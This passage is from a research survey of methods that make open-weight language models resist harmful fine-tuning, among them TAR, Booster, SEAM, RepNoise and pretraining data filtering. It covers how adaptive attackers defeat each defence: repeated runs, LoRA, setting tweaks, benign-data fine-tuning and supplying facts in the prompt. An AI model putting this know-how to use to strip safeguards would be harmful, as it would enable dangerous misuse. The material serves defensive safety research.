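If the defender keeps repeating this and has no other objective, the weight settles at about −1.69, and a one-step attack then only gets the model back to guessing. But suppose the model's harmless ability is best at $\theta=0$ and worsens as the weight moves away, with a retain loss of $\theta^2/10$. With both $\lambda$s at 1, the weight settles at −0.71 and the attacked model answers correctly with a probability of 0.65. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 4 lowers that probability to 0.57 but more than triples the retain loss, from 0.05 to 0.17.

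The same trade-off appeared in the real model. When $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was raised from 1 to 4, the setting that Tamirisa and colleagues chose for their main results, average biosecurity accuracy after attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 62.5% to 54.7%.

### Why entropy worked better

The defender could instead maximise the attacker's loss after the attack, as earlier researchers had done with smaller models. The attacker's loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, which has no upper limit. In the invented example, the defender's slope would be $1-p$, which never reaches zero, so training would keep pushing the weight down indefinitely. It would also produce a model that reliably picks the wrong option before any attack, so anyone could find the right answer to a two-option question by taking the option the model rejects.

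Entropy is at most $\log V$ for a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, or about 11.76 for Llama-3's 128,256 tokens. It reaches this maximum when the model assigns every token the same probability. Once the attacked model is at this point, the defender can gain nothing more from raising entropy.

Cross-entropy caused trouble even when Tamirisa and colleagues capped it. The model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so the attacker recovered quickly. With entropy, the defence eventually worked throughout the simulated attack. They describe the goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value instead of only raising its starting point. In a test attack on the finished biosecurity model, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, whereas a model protected by an earlier unlearning method lost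 its protection within 20.

Training a model to be uncertain about hazardous text (raising its entropy) isn't enough without the simulated attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues left the attacks out, the model scored 33.2% on the biosecurity questions before attack and 65.8% after.

### Results for hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two models in 24 ways each, varying the data, the training method and its settings. The table shows percentages of correct answers, and those marked "after" are averages over the attacks. General knowledge covers the MMLU subjects not closely related to the hazardous one. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

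| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The biosecurity result is the most impressive because that is where the undefended model scored furthest above guessing, by 45.5 points. The average attack on the TAR model recovered only 10.2 of those points. The other knowledge-removal methods in the comparison scored between 61.3% and 66% after attack. But TAR's loss of 12.6 points of general knowledge is a serious drawback for a developer, because users would notice it every day and the protection would matter only during an attack.

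An average over attacks is also a poor guide to worst-case security. Tamirisa and colleagues report that the protection was less dependable against LoRA and against some training settings outside the range they had simulated. It depends heavily on which attacks are simulated. When they left one type of attack out of the training, that attack raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. When they included a short version of it, a much longer version raised accuracy to only 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, which is fair, but it also means that an attack nobody thought of may work well.

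TAR's protection also depends on how long the attack lasts. It held well beyond the 64 simulated steps, and simulating longer attacks made it last longer. After another research group re-tested the method, however, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds. As a result, their test attacks had used the training examples in orders that had already occurred during the simulations. With the fault corrected, the protection held for 500 steps across different orders, but at 1,000 steps it depended on the order.

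Honest users can still fine-tune a tamper-resistant model on harmless data, a property that Rosati and colleagues call trainability. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous knowledge rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where the safeguard survived an attack, the attacked model usually lost much of its general knowledge as well. Someone whose harmless dataset happened to contain some of the protected material could therefore end up with a poor model without knowing why.

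### Why refusals are harder to protect

To protect refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues kept the two loops but replaced the entropy loss with the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on pairs of answers. The simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful replies. The outer loop then computes the loss for the attacked copy on a harmful request paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The loss is low if the copy favours the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than a reference model does.

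They tested the resulting model with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests combined with known tricks for getting past refusals, and with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of 10.

| Model | Attack success rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning (average of five attacks) | MT-Bench before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
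| The same model with TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

After an attack, the TAR model still complied with almost two thirds of the harmful requests. This was an improvement of 8.6 points over ordinary safety training, but the model became clearly worse at conversation and complied twice as often before any tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues say that compliance before an attack was not their priority and suggest combining TAR with a safeguard that is stronger at that stage. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but no developer would release this model in place of the original.

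The gap between the two versions is partly due to what the attacker has to achieve. A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject must learn it again, and the defender can make that learning slow. A model that merely refuses still has the knowledge and skill to answer, so the attacker only needs to make it prefer answering to refusing. Entropy gives the defender a natural stopping point in the first case, since a model that considers every token equally likely is useless as a source on pathogens. The DPO loss has no such stopping point. It rewards a preference for refusing but leaves the harmful answer intact, and Tamirisa and colleagues note that it doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat.

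The entropy loss would also be hard to use for refusals. Harmful requests cover many subjects, and answering them draws on the same grammar, planning and general knowledge as answering helpfully. Training a model to produce noise whenever it complies with a harmful request could damage much of that shared ability.

Restraint about persuasion resembles the refusal case but is more extreme, because developers have to leave the skill in place and protect only the model's unwillingness to misuse it. Tamirisa and colleagues did not measure persuasion attempts. If their results are any guide, TAR's effect on a model that declines to argue for human trafficking would be closer to the fall from 72.5% to 63.9% in the refusal case than to the halving of biosecurity accuracy.

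### Vaccine and Booster

TAR is designed for open-weight models, but several related methods assume an attacker with much less control. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider a company that sells fine-tuning through an API. Some of the examples in a customer's dataset are harmful, and the company can't tell which. Before any customer arrives, the company can use two datasets of its own: harmful requests with safe answers, and harmful requests with harmful answers.

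Vaccine, an earlier method that three of the same researchers developed, uses only the safe answers. Its starting point was an observation about embeddings, the internal representations that a model forms of its input. Harmful fine-tuning makes the embeddings of the safety data drift, and refusals fail as they do. Vaccine therefore disturbs the embeddings on purpose during safety training:

$$\min_{w}\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} f_\epsilon(w)$$

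In this formula, $w$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon$ for a disturbance no larger than $\rho$, and $f_\epsilon(w)$ for the loss on the safety data under that disturbance. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging disturbance by following the slope of the loss with respect to the embeddings. The outer minimisation trains the model to give safe answers despite it. Training does not simulate an attacker changing the weights, so the method depends on the artificial disturbance resembling the drift that harmful data would cause.

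Booster does simulate the attacker, for a single step. Its objective is

$$\min_w\; f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\Big(w-\alpha\tfrac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\Big)\right)$$

where $f$ is the loss on the safe answers and $h$ the loss on the harmful ones. The expression inside the inner brackets is the model after one harmful training step of length $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts. The difference between the two values of $h$ is therefore the progress that an attacker would make in one step, and Booster keeps this progress small. To avoid second derivatives it uses the same kind of approximation as TAR.

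In the invented one-weight example, the attacker's loss fell from 0.69 to 0.31. TAR's outer loss depends only on the model after the attack, while Booster penalizes the drop of 0.38. A model can therefore satisfy Booster without having a high loss on harmful answers, as long as small changes to its weights barely change that loss. In practice, Booster raised the harmful loss only from 1.58 to 1.74, while ordinary safety training raised it to 3.92. Huang and colleagues had also tried a term closer to TAR's, which pushed the attacker's loss up directly, but the model collapsed into repeating a single word.

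They tested the methods on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, most of them from a harmless task, judging whether a piece of text is positive or negative. These are the percentages of unsafe answers to new harmful requests:

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

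Booster did much better than Vaccine here, but its protection weakened as the amount of harmful data grew. With 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, 50.9% of the model's answers were unsafe. Booster's protection also depended heavily on the customer's task. When the harmless part of the data was general instructions and answers, Booster reduced unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Many customers probably upload data more like this than like one-word verdicts.

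The method is also sensitive to its settings. Lengthening the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of unsafe answers from 8.3% to 72.4%. Huang and colleagues point out that the best settings differ between tasks, and a provider has to choose them before it knows what its customers will do. The extra computing time is modest, though. Safety training takes about three times as long, but it happens only once, and customers' jobs don't become slower.

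### A hybrid of the two

Since Vaccine acts on the embeddings and Booster on the weights, a developer can use both. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combine them in a method called VaccineBooster. At each training step they compute the slope of the safety loss with the embeddings disturbed, as in Vaccine, and call it $g_s$. They compute the slope of the harmful loss before and after a simulated harmful step, as in Booster, and call these $g_h$ and $\tilde g_h$. The model then moves against

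$$g_{\text{final}}=g_s+\lambda(g_h-\tilde g_h)$$

The stated attacker is again a customer who hides harmful examples in an otherwise harmless upload, and the provider controls only the safety training done before the customer's fine-tuning. In the experiment, however, all 500 of the attacker's examples were harmful.

After that attack, the hybrid's answers had the lowest average score from OpenAI's moderation system, 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. Yet the hybrid refused only 20% of the harmful requests, while Booster refused 50%. Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing the embeddings mainly affects what a model writes, and that Booster's term mainly affects whether it refuses. If so, a defence might reduce one kind of harm and leave another alone. But the test consisted of ten requests and one run per method. When the researchers trained the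 hybrid again with identical settings, it refused 40% instead of 20%, so, as they acknowledge, the difference from Booster could easily be noise. They also didn't compare these methods with ordinary safety training.

Better evidence on combining Booster and Vaccine comes from Huang and colleagues' own paper, which tested the combination with less safety data than in its main experiments. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the combination gave 41.2% unsafe answers, compared with 45.1% for Booster alone and 62.1% for Vaccine alone. The improvement over Booster is small for the extra computing.

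### SEAM, the self-destructing model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) developed SEAM, which is meant to make a model useless if an attacker succeeds in training it on harmful data. They assume that the attacker has full access to the weights and can choose the training method and tune its settings. They describe this as a stronger threat than the API attacks in most earlier research on alignment-stage defences.

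The method relies on the direction in which training moves the weights. Let $g_a$ be the slope of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the slope of the loss $\ell_b$ on harmless data. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_a$, the harmless loss changes to approximately

$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx \ell_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b$$

The product $g_a\cdot g_b$ is positive when the two slopes point in similar directions, so that harmful training also improves the model a little at harmless tasks, and negative when they point in opposite directions, so that every step towards the attacker's goal makes the model worse at those tasks. Wang and colleagues train the model towards a negative product by minimising the cosine similarity of $g_a$ and $g_b$, which is 1 for slopes in the same direction and −1 for slopes in opposite directions.

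Two more terms support the cosine term. The first raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model lost nearly all its general ability during the defensive training itself. The shortcut in TAR and Booster does not work for the cosine term, because SEAM has to change the slopes themselves. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the second derivatives by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the slopes change.

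Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the SEAM model on harmful data in increasingly strong attacks. Weak attacks left it safe, and the strongest brought its general accuracy below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. They counted an attack as successful only if the model scored above 10% for harmfulness and above 30% for general ability, and none of the attacks in their main test met both conditions.

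Another of their experiments looks less favourable to the defence by the same rule. They built the defence with seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the remaining ones. The weakest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model, and left general accuracy at 49.7%. By their own definition, the attack narrowly succeeded. Stronger attacks did trigger the collapse, so an attacker who stopped early would have done slightly better than one who continued.

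The natural way to attack SEAM is to teach the model the harmful task while protecting its general ability. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this and report that the defence held, but they leave attacks designed specifically to get around self-destruction to future research. They were also unable to test very large models.

For persuasion, the difficulty would be to give harmful and harmless training opposite effects when the texts are so alike. If fine-tuning on a charity's appeals set off the same trap as fine-tuning on an extremist recruiter's messages, it would ruin the charity's model too. A test with 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless is somewhat encouraging. Fine-tuning on them left SEAM's general ability intact, and the model still refused 98% of unsafe requests afterwards. Wang and colleagues did not run a similar test with honest and manipulative appeals.

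## Can the harmful ability be taken out of the model before release?

TAR protected biosecurity safeguards far better than it protected refusals, largely because an attacker had to restore knowledge that had been removed from the biosecurity model. A developer could try to get the same advantage for other harms by releasing a model that lacks the harmful ability. The developer could either erase the ability from a finished model or filter the relevant text out of the pretraining data so that the model never acquires it.

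### Representation noising

Safety training often leaves harmful abilities in place, under what Li and colleagues describe in their survey of fine-tuning security as a thin "wrapper". Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to erase these abilities with a method they call RepNoise, presented in *Representation Noising*.

RepNoise therefore works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer. It pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise. Later layers then receive little information they can use to produce a harmful answer, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model should recover less of the harmful ability.

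The developer needs pairs of examples, each with one harmful question, a harmful answer and a safe answer. Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 pairs in their main experiment. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability loss, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, is the ordinary next-token loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low keeps the model fluent and preserves its refusals.

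The ascent loss, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, is the same next-token loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it, which makes harmful answers less probable. Rosati and colleagues compute this loss at every layer by applying the model's output step to each layer's activations as if that layer were the last. Otherwise, training could raise the loss by changing only the final layers. They also take the logarithm of the ascent loss, because the raw loss can grow large enough to outweigh the other two parts of the objective.

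The noise loss, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$, measures how much the activations on harmful answers differ from random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It leaves out the question's tokens, since the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

The multipliers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the noise and ascent losses. In the main experiment, one was 1 and the other 0.001, but the paper's formula and algorithm attach them to opposite losses, so it is unclear which loss was multiplied by 0.001.

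### The information-theoretic argument

Rosati and colleagues justify the noise with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $X$ be a harmful text that goes into the model, $Z$ the activations it produces and $Y$ the model's output. The model computes its output from the activations alone, so

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

By the data-processing inequality, a model's later steps can lose information about the input but can't restore it. If the activations on harmful text were pure noise, the mutual information between text and activations, $I(X;Z)$, would be zero and the output could not depend on the text.

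The inequality holds for fixed weights, but an attacker changes the weights and therefore the activations. To account for this, Rosati and colleagues borrow a formula for the probability that training will get from one set of weights to another in a given time. In their simplified version, the probability depends on how far the loss has to fall and how steep it is along the way. They argue that lowering the mutual information makes both less favourable to the attacker. Under their theorem, the best starting weights for a defender are those that minimise $I(X;Z)$ on harmful data.

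The theorem is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee, because its proof relies on some generous assumptions. The proof ignores the randomness in training and sets to zero a term for how the slopes spread out or converge, though Rosati and colleagues admit that this term may play a major role. It also assumes that lowering the information raises the loss, while the result they cite shows the reverse, that raising the loss lowers the information. And it treats steep slopes as an obstacle to the attacker, though steep slopes usually make training faster, which is why TAR's designers wanted a flat loss.

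The RepNoise paper's own measurements give little direct support to the theory that the method works by removing information about harmfulness from the model. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful text from harmless text using only the model's activations. If RepNoise had removed much of this information, the probe should have done worse. At the main setting, its average accuracy fell by just 0.003, which was not statistically significant. A different setting lowered accuracy significantly but gave a much weaker defence. These results don't refute the theory, because the probe tests whether a model can recognise harmful text, which is different from being able to write it.

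There is better evidence that the defence has to extend to the network's early layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten of the model's 32 layers unchanged during RepNoise, the protection disappeared.

### How RepNoise performed

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 kinds of harm. A separate classifier rated the model's answers to 300 new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model averaged 0.05 before the attack and 0.72 to 0.74 after training on 10,000 harmful examples, depending on the training settings. The RepNoise model scored 0.12 to 0.13 after the same attacks. Neither extra safety training nor Vaccine protected the model, which scored 0.72 or more with either defense. GPT-4, which graded answers on a five-point scale, gave the attacked RepNoise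 model 1.81 and the attacked undefended model 4.27.

The defender had an advantage in this test because RepNoise had trained on the same examples that the attacker used. Other tests removed that advantage. The table gives the range of scores across training settings. The scores for toxic text come from a different classifier.

| Data used for RepNoise | Data used by the attacker | Undefended | RepNoise |
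|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | The same 10,000 examples | 0.72–0.74 | 0.12–0.13 |
| The same dataset without five kinds of harm | 1,000 examples of the missing kinds | 0.40–0.81 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.40–0.74 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Harmful questions and answers | Toxic text | 0.40–0.74 | 0.63–0.68 |

RepNoise held up well against kinds of harm it had not seen, such as violent crime or invasions of privacy, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. It failed when the attacker switched from harmful answers to toxic text. It also failed after a much smaller change, when Rosati and colleagues attacked the model with 100 of the 330 harmful requests compiled by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which are much like those in BeaverTails. The harmfulness score rose to 0.74. When they added the other 230 requests to the defence, the same attack produced a score of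 0.01. RepNoise therefore depends on the defender having data much like the attacker's, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely.

The defended model learned harmless tasks as well as the original. On five tasks that turn a description, say of a restaurant, into structured data, their scores after training differed by at most 0.01. This harmless training mostly left the defence intact. A later attack with 1,000 harmful examples produced harmfulness scores of 0.08 or less after four of the tasks and 0.27 after the fifth, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 for the undefended model. Training on Alpaca's everyday instructions, however, increased harmfulness more in a RepNoise model (from 1.16 to 2.13 on GPT-4's five-point scale) than in the undefended model (from 1.02 to 1.68).

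General ability hardly changed, with the model's MMLU score falling from 46% to 45%. But users would notice more refusals. The model fully answered 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%, mainly because it hedged more often.

### Failures its designers report

Rosati and colleagues found stronger fine-tuning attacks that brought the harmfulness score back to 0.74. The defence was also very sensitive to how they trained it. Training it for two passes over the data instead of one raised the score after attack from 0.12 to 0.78. Even the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the order of the examples and other random details of training, made a large difference. With the seed used throughout the paper, the score after the strongest attack in the main test was about 0.1, but with two others it was 0.75 and 0.77. (The paper's text describes one of those two seeds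 as more robust than its table does.) A developer could check for a bad seed before release, but this sensitivity suggests that the method did not reliably remove the ability.

RepNoise also needs a model that already refuses harmful requests. On the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, RepNoise lowered the harmfulness score to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples raised it to 0.73, almost the same as without the defence.

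Some of RepNoise's apparent successes on other models were cases where the model had collapsed and no longer gave coherent answers. After harmful fine-tuning, a defended Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn with repetitive nonsense about corn, which the classifier scored as harmless. SEAM causes such a collapse on purpose, but RepNoise was meant to leave the model usable. Because collapse can be mistaken for a successful defense, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) marks collapsed models separately in its results. The paper still lists RepNoise and TAR as the only published methods with public models that gave some resistance to harmful fine-tuning, though RepNoise did not do well when other researchers re-tested it.

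### Filtering the pretraining data

Erasing an ability is hard partly because a model's knowledge is not stored in one place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterward. Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem, but it requires developers to decide before training begins what the model should not know.

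The largest open test of this with language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and compared those trained on all the data with those trained on data filtered to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the target subjects. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model trained as a classifier processes the remaining documents and picks out the ones to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

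A cruder version, the "strong" filter, discarded every document containing two or more terms. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a final phase richer in scientific text. The "weak" filter applied the same rule in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5%.

Measuring what the models had failed to learn took some care, because WMDP's multiple-choice format gives away many answers. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. In a second test they didn't show the options at all, and instead checked which of the four answers the model considered most probable. These are the percentages of correct answers before any attack, where guessing would give 25% on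 the first three tests:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, harder multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to the level of guessing when they couldn't see the answer options. They still did better than chance on the multiple-choice version, which may reflect skill at answering such questions more than knowledge of viruses. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly or not at all.

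O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They found no earlier study that had used as many steps to try to recover this kind of knowledge from a model of at least a billion parameters. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. These safeguards included circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate.

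Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands more at little extra cost, so the researchers don't claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, and estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. It is unknown how much data an attacker with truly dangerous aims would need.

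The unfiltered model also answered only 53% of the full set of biology questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended Llama model in the TAR experiments. Filtering therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

### Does filtering hold in other tests?

Other groups also find that filtering works better than later removal, but their estimates of the difference vary widely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects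 grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend for models trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins harmed performance on viral proteins more in larger models and didn't affect performance on other proteins.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suggests that filtering can be undone with far less data. The study also filtered out medical text, for models of up to about a billion parameters. An attacker needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to make a filtered model predict such text as well as the unfiltered one. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 3,000 times as many.

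The two results measure different things, so they can both be right. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. That depends heavily on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up from a few papers, whereas answering a question about a particular virus requires knowing a specific fact. Their models were also much smaller, and an unfiltered model that never learned much medicine is easy for a filtered one to match. Still, their result is a reason not to treat the figures from *Deep Ignorance* as typical.

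Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by occasionally taking a step during pretraining that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents, which is the idea behind RepNoise's ascent term. In the largest model, this increased the text an attacker needed about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, with little effect on general loss, but the increase was only threefold in the smallest model. O'Brien and colleagues had earlier tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit.

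### When the prompt supplies what is missing

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but a user can still supply them by pasting a paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new biology questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading a particular paper's abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Models with circuit breaking were much worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. A filtered model with circuit breaking also resisted several other attacks better than a model with either method alone. But none of the defences worked when the attacker combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt.

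A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it, and how much this matters depends on how easy the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the right paper for the model could have read it without the model. A capable model might still help a novice to understand and apply it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available but advises against relying on it alone, partly because of this weakness. A company that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by training a filtered model and giving only trusted users a version connected to a library of the missing material.

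### Missing knowledge and suppressed behaviour

Filtering worked much less well when the target was behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of compliance.

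The group that built those models had suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, but not of precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. They present this as a hypothesis, and two small models aren't enough to confirm or refute it, but Rathi and Radford's experiments are consistent with it. Their filtered models knew little medicine but learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

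The difference is probably due to how far the attacker's examples carry over to other requests. A hundred facts about one virus teach a model little about other viruses, so an attacker has to supply most of the information the filter removed. The same number of examples of obedience can make a model obey requests on every subject it knows, because it only has to learn to obey.

This also helps to explain RepNoise's failures. BeaverTails includes questions on topics such as picking pockets, which a model can answer from ordinary knowledge that no developer would want to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 new questions made the defended model harmful again, but it can hardly have taught the model how to commit a wide range of crimes. Most of the ability that RepNoise aimed to remove must still have been there, and in this case the method seems only to have suppressed the harmful behaviour.

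Many harms require both specialised knowledge and general skills. Writing malware takes some specialised knowledge and a lot of ordinary programming, so a filter could remove the specialised part and leave a model that still programs well. Toxic writing and manipulative persuasion have hardly any specialised part to remove. Manipulative persuasion draws on skills that a model can learn from almost any novel, advertisement or speech.

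## Do these built-in defences hold when attackers adapt?

Most of the evidence for TAR, RepNoise and SEAM comes from their designers, who have to guess which attacks to test. An attacker can choose a method to suit the finished model and try again after each failure. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and several groups have now tried such attacks on these defences.

### The same attacks, run five times

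Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) carried out the first thorough check in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They tested the RepNoise and TAR models that the designers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that the designers claimed the models could withstand. They also consulted both groups to make sure they had reproduced the methods correctly.

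Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original model, code, data, training settings and harmfulness classifier, changing only the order of the attacker's training examples. The original code kept this order fixed, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. Rosati and colleagues had reported harmfulness scores of 0.12 to 0.13 after these attacks. But at two of the three training settings, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

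Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the attacks from the TAR paper on the biosecurity model. In the original results, two had failed completely and the third had raised the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%. The undefended model scores about 70%, and guessing scores 25%.

The original figures were accurate, since all of them fell within the range of the repeats. They were simply a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. If one run of an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds is

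$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works three times in ten will usually look like a failure if it is tried once, but five tries give an 83% chance of at least one success. Because the weights are public, an attacker can start each attempt from a fresh copy of the model.

### Small changes to the attack

The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own fine-tuning programs. When Qi and colleagues used a popular standard program with the same settings, attacks on both models generally became more reliable, and RepNoise gave hardly any protection. One attack on TAR had sometimes failed, but it worked consistently after a small change to the training settings.

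They found that change by studying how TAR works. Its protection seemed to depend partly on making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and an attacker who knows this can plan for it. TAR's designers had varied many training settings in their tests, but a list of settings chosen in advance is unlikely to include every adjustment such an attacker would try.

Tamirisa and colleagues also reported their results in a way that made TAR look stronger. The first version of their paper described tests against 28 "adversaries". For the biosecurity model, 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the protection in both the designers' own tests and the re-evaluation. Suppose 26 attacks left a model at 28% accuracy and two raised it to 65%. The average of 30.6% would make the defence look successful, but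 an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

### Was the knowledge gone?

A model can score badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and still have the knowledge. Qi and colleagues showed this with the first release of TAR's biosecurity model, before anyone had attacked it. The standard WMDP test scores only the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, and on that test the model did no better than guessing. When they put the questions in an ordinary chat format and let the model answer in its own words, it got more than 45% right. The results were similar whether GPT-4o or human readers identified the chosen options in the replies.

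Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to one of the datasets they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. It contained a good deal of the biology the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the dataset and trained a second version of the model. Qi and colleagues confirmed that changing the test format no longer raised its score, and used this version for their main tests.

A further experiment suggests that neither defence removed what it was meant to remove. If a model lacks some knowledge, fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain that knowledge shouldn't restore it. Yet Qi and colleagues largely restored RepNoise's harmful answers by fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. They also restored most of the second TAR model's hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning it on text covering knowledge its designers wanted it to keep. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned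 their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the missing knowledge did not return.

This changes the explanation for why TAR worked better on biosecurity than on refusals. TAR apparently left much of the biosecurity knowledge in the weights but made it hard to reach. The earlier explanation was that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject again.

### What TAR cost the model

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the loss of general ability with MMLU, on which TAR lowered the score by about ten points. Qi and colleagues tried a wider range of tests. These are percentages, and in the last two rows a higher number means more unsafe answers:

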